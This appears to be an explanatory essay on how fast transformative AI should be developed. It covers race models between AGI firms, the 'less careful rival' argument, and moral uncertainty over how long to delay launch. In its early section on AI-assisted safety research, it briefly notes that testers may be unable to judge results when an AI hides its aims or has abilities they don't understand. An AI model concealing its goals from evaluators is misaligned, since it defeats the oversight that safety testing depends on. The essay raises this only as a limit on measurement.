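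A commenter on the forum post *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* notes that researchers lack good tests of alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The commenter adds that researchers haven't established that misalignment gets predictably worse as models become more capable. If it doesn't, Gan's scenario exaggerates the danger of the last months, and a delay would prevent less harm. But with poor tests, researchers could also miss a trend that exists.

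AI systems might make safety research much more productive by doing it themselves. Amodei thinks today's models already have. Gan finds this encouraging but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they could use. If an experiment showed AI systems solving a well-defined safety problem faster than people, it would be evidence only about that problem. Researchers can score such experiments only if they can recognise a good answer. In the dangerous cases they may be unable to, because an AI is hiding its aims or has abilities that its testers don't understand.

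Such an experiment also would not show whether the solution still worked on stronger models. If half of early safety knowledge became useless as AI advanced, Gan's learn-first plan would require research to be more productive than the fitted value. Research could therefore produce a large measured improvement on present models but little protection at the end, where most of the danger in his scenario lies.

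### A race that nobody chose

Competition might not produce the safest speed of development, even if that speed is high. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms compete, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a greater risk of catastrophe.

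When the number of firms exceeds a critical value, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example simpler than the model, suppose the winner gains 10 if all goes well, and every firm loses 30 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. With a 30% risk of catastrophe, the winner can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and a loser can expect −9. If nobody built AGI, every firm would get 0.

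A firm that drops out while the others continue still faces the catastrophe, so it expects −9. If four equally matched firms race, each expects −7.25. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, although all would be better off if none took part. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago public policy school's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) that the firms would suffer from a catastrophe either way, so they may as well try to win.

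Whether the firms could stop together depends on the risk a lone developer would face. If the risk stayed at 30%, a firm that raced alone would expect a payoff of −2, so it would prefer to stop once it was sure the others had. If a lone firm could cut the risk to 10% by taking more care, it would expect a payoff of 6 and have a reason to start again. Only the second case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agreement to stop would need much stronger enforcement.

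The argument that fast development serves people alive now does not justify such a race. In Bostrom's analogy, a patient chooses surgery after comparing its risk with the alternatives, and may wait for a better surgeon. In a race, developers react to one another, and they use resources that could have made the operation safer to start it sooner. They also have little opportunity for the pause that Bostrom recommends just before launch. A race weakens Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second mechanism too, because competition discourages the sacrifices for safety that are supposed to make a richer world safer.

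The race might still be better than no AI for people alive today. The firms' payoffs leave out most of the benefit to patients, so a race could be a net loss for every firm and still a net gain for the public. But defending the race on that basis requires comparing its benefits and risks with those of other available paths. There is also little sign that the public chose the pace. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

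In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms then have room to invest in safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. A public project that put safety first might lower the risk by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

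### A less careful rival

Defenders of rapid development often reply that a country or company that slows down alone will let someone worse take the lead. According to the same forum post, Aschenbrenner made this argument about China in 2024 and called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The newsletter article *AI acceleration* connects his worry to Ord's idea of a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime keeps control for ever. Such a regime could permanently reduce welfare without killing anyone, so it might also count as an existential catastrophe.

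Whether the reply succeeds depends on how likely the rival is to take the lead and how much more dangerous its success would be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading developer would cause a catastrophe with probability 20% if it launched now and 10% if it waited a year. The less careful rival would cause one with probability 40%. If q is the chance that the rival overtakes during the wait, waiting lowers the total risk when

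(1 − q) × 10% + q × 40% < 20%, which means q < 1/3.

If the rival's risk were 80%, the limit would fall to one in seven. If the rival were no more dangerous than the leader is today, waiting would be safer at any q below 1.

The length of the delay also matters. The AI Futures Project, whose figures Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the leading country, acting alone, could spend several extra months on safety work without losing its lead, but it could not delay for many years. A single company has less time, because its domestic competitors may be much closer behind.

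The rival's behaviour may also depend on the leader's. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fast competitors push a firm to move resources from safety to speed, so a credible commitment to go more slowly should lead competitors to slow down too. But a promise that rivals can't verify provides little reassurance, and governments fear losing military power as well as profits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (June 2026) described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

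One argument against slowing down is that it could let a more reckless rival take the lead. If each side in a race sees the other as the reckless one, both can use this argument to justify speeding up, which increases the danger for both. The argument therefore applies to slowing down alone, not to a slowdown that both sides can verify. Where no such agreement is possible, it supports keeping a lead, and the leader can use part of that lead for safety research.

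## Choosing a pace when the aggregation principles disagree

Even if researchers knew exactly how much each year of delay would lower the risk, supporters of the total view and the person-affecting view could still disagree about whether delay was worthwhile. More debate is unlikely to produce a principle that everyone can accept, because the conditions people want it to meet contradict one another.

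### Why every principle has an unwelcome result

Take three imaginary populations, where a life at welfare 100 is excellent and a life at welfare 2 is barely worth living.

| Population | Who lives | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 |
| B | The same million at 101, and 999 million others at 1 | 1.1 |
| C | The same billion people as in B, all at 2 | 2 |

Many people would accept each of these claims:

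- B is better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people have lives worth living.
- C is better than B, because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally.
- If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.
- C is not better than A, because a billion barely good lives do not make up for losing a million excellent ones.

The four claims cannot all be true, so every aggregation principle is inconsistent with at least one. On the total view, C is better than A, which is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, and on a critical-level view with the level set at 5, B is not better than A. On the person-affecting view, B is better than A and C is better than B, but A is better than C because the only people who live in both are far worse off in C, so each population is worse than one of the others.

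Gustaf Arrhenius and other philosophers have proved a series of impossibility theorems of this kind. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, say the theorems show that anyone who avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must accept some other counterintuitive result, such as rankings that go round in a circle. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, describes choosing a principle as choosing which intuition to give up. Some of these results may be much harder to accept than others, so the principles need not be equally plausible, but the theorems do make it unreasonable to be certain of any one principle.

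### Deciding while unsure

Sometimes the principles agree. In the launch model with 100 generations, waiting a generation is better on the total view, on the average view if it uses the expected average, and on any critical-level view with a level below about 4.8. Waiting is most clearly worse on a view that counts only the present generation.

A simple way to decide is to follow the view one finds most plausible. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result depends on how finely one divides the views. Suppose someone gives 20% credence each to the total, average and critical-level views, and 40% to the view that counts only the present generation. If they follow the view they find most plausible, they will launch now, although they are 60% confident that waiting is better.

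Most philosophers who have written about the problem prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by multiplying what is at stake on each view by one's credence in it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this approach at book length. In the launch model with 100 generations, waiting costs the present generation 2.5 units of welfare, but it raises the expected total by 96.5. If p is the credence in the total view and the rest goes to the view that counts only the present generation, waiting has the higher expected value when

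p × 96.5 > (1 − p) × 2.5, which means p > 2.5/99, or about 2.5%.

Someone who is 97% sure that only the present generation matters should therefore still choose the slow path. This calculation assumes that a unit of welfare for a living person is worth the same on both views, which differ only about whether later people count too. The assumption is natural, but some philosophers deny that anyone can compare amounts of value across moral theories.

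### When the largest number decides

The 2.5% threshold depends on how many generations the model includes. With N generations, it is 2.5/(N − 1).

| Generations counted | Gain from waiting on the total view | Credence in the total view needed to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 28% |
| 100 | 96.5 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 996.5 | 0.25% |
| 40,000 (about a million years) | 39,996.5 | 0.006% |

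A longer future raises the stakes on the total view, while the loss to the present generation stays at 2.5. Greaves and Ord prove that this happens whenever a fixed gain for living people comes with some risk of extinction. However little credence someone gives the total view, a large enough future population makes it decisive. In their numerical example, humanity can expect another million years, and living people can lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 if they give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The total view then determines the choice if someone's credence in it is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

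People can have good reason to let an unlikely possibility decide what they do. They insure their homes even though they think the chance of ever making a claim is below 1%. But the same reasoning seems to lead to absurd choices in Pascal's Mugging, where a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you an enormous reward. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt.

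Greaves and Ord consider extinction risk closer to insurance, because the total view has serious defenders and probably deserves at least 1% credence. In the launch model, a 1% credence is enough to justify waiting if humanity can expect more than 251 generations, or about 6,300 years. Greaves and Ord also say it would not be unreasonable to reject the method for letting the total view dominate.

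The comparison with insurance is persuasive when we give the total view 10% or 20% credence and the future under discussion lasts a few thousand years, but it is much weaker when the credence needed is a few thousandths of a percent.

The method also does not always favour caution. Someone with equal credence in the total view and a critical-level view with the level at 10 should, by Greaves and Ord's formula, act as if the level were 5. In the launch model with 100 generations, that is just high enough to favour launching now. Even a little credence that AI successors would have far more welfare than people could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Anyone who goes by the largest number when it supports the slow path has to go by it in these cases too.

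### Stakes of equal size

A different method rescales the views so that each has the same amount at stake. If the loss of 2.5 and the gain of 96.5 both count as 1, waiting is better only when the total view has more than 50% credence. Mogensen explains that with only two options and this kind of scaling, no view can swamp another, so Greaves and Ord's result depends on keeping the same scale from one choice to the next.

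The method gives each view equal influence, but it discards information by treating a choice as equally important on both views even when it is trivial on one and momentous on the other. The result can also depend on options that are not best on either view. Suppose we add a permanent ban on transformative AI, which leaves every generation at welfare 1. The ban is no better than waiting on either view, but it is so bad on the total view that the gap between launching now and waiting becomes a smaller part of that view's range. Waiting is then justified only if we have at least 78% credence in the total view, up from 50%.

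Mogensen writes that MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling for theories that lack a common unit of value. The total view and a view limited to living people seem to share one, so the argument for taking the stakes at face value is stronger for this pair. The main reason to resist it is the fear that huge numbers would determine every decision.

### A bargain over the length of the delay

The moral parliament is meant to avoid both problems. In Bostrom (2009), *Moral uncertainty*, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The proposal with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each proposal's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, who might live selfishly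 but donate part of their income to research on existential risk.

Bostrom called the person-affecting view a possible caucus in this parliament but left open what that caucus would agree to. There is little to negotiate if the only options are launching now and waiting a generation. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from economics, and finds that in the basic two-option case it recommends a lottery with odds equal to the credences in the two views. Adding a compromise option can change the recommendation. If each view gives its own favourite a value of 1, the other's favourite 0, and the compromise 0.7, the formula selects the compromise whenever each view has between 30% and 70% credence.

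Shorter delays are such compromises. The next table extends the launch model, using invented risks that fall quickly at first and then more slowly. The extended model spreads each generation's welfare evenly over 25 years and assumes that a failed launch eliminates whatever welfare remains.

| Delay | Launch risk | Expected welfare, present generation | Expected total, 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
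| None | 30% | 3.50 | 350 |
| 2 years | 24% | 3.58 | 380 |
| 5 years | 18% | 3.48 | 409 |
| 10 years | 14% | 2.98 | 429 |
| 25 years | 10% | 1.00 | 447 |

Both caucuses prefer a two-year delay to an immediate launch. Extending the delay to five years takes about 0.1 from the present generation and adds about 30 to the total. Another 15 years of delay takes nearly 2 more from the present generation and adds about 18 more to the total.

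The Nash formula takes each side's gain over what it would get if talks failed, raises it to the power of that side's credence, and multiplies the results. If failed talks would give each side its worst result in the table, the formula selects ten years when both sides have 50% credence and five when the caucus for living people has 75%. If we instead take the stakes at face value, the full 25 years is best whenever the total view has more than 10% credence.

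The delegates could also trade across issues. Those for the total view might support heavy spending on ordinary medical research during the delay, which would cost little compared with what they think is at stake and would help the patients who lose most from waiting. In return, delegates for living people might accept a longer delay. They would still disagree among themselves, since the old and sick want an earlier launch than the young. Most living people could therefore probably accept a delay that lasts only while safety is improving quickly, as in Bostrom's advice to pause briefly before deployment. If safety improved slowly from the start, there would be no obvious point at which to end the delay.

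Newberry and Ord show that the parliament's votes can form a cycle, with majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. If the delegates vote on each issue separately, they can also make a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. Voting on everything at once solves this second problem but makes the result almost impossible to work out. The Nash formula is more precise, but using it requires specifying what happens if talks fail, and as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge, there is no obvious fact about what happens when moral theories fail to agree. The parliament is more useful for finding a promising compromise than for setting the exact length of a delay.

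### Whom governments should answer to

Bostrom proposed the parliament to handle one person's moral doubts, but a government has to act for citizens who disagree. There is a good case that it should answer mainly to those alive now. They pay the taxes, obey the laws and can remove leaders who serve them badly. Nobody can ask people in the year 3000 what they want, so a leader who claims to act for them could use that claim to justify almost any sacrifice. Because this argument is about authority, someone can believe that the total view is true and still deny that a government may impose it on people who reject it.

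But living citizens include children, who cannot vote and have the most years to lose. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and a catastrophe caused by an American company would kill the other 96% too. The US government's duty to its own citizens gives it no authority to accept that risk for everyone else.

Citizens also care about what outlasts them, and a government that ignored this would be putting a theory of their interests ahead of what they want. Mogensen notes that some philosophers value humanity's survival because it preserves something precious that already exists, not because it would add happy lives. Citizens can share that concern without accepting the total view. The concern also need not grow with every generation added to the forecast, so it would not overwhelm their other interests as the total view can.

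In the forum debate over Bostrom's paper, one participant who doubted that this concern is strong cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues. When asked in the most straightforward way, people in the survey did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is evidence that the public does not hold the total view, but it does not show that people are indifferent to extinction.

The table of delays shows roughly how strong the concern would have to be to justify a longer wait. Moving from two years to five lowers each living person's welfare by about 0.1 units and reduces the risk by 6 percentage points. Citizens would gain from the longer delay if each valued humanity's survival, apart from its effect on their own life, at more than about 1.6 units. That is roughly a third of the welfare of a whole life after a successful launch. Moving from five years to ten lowers welfare by 0.5 units per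 person and reduces the risk by only 4 points. Citizens would gain from this delay only if each valued survival at more than 12.5 units, the welfare of two and a half such lives.
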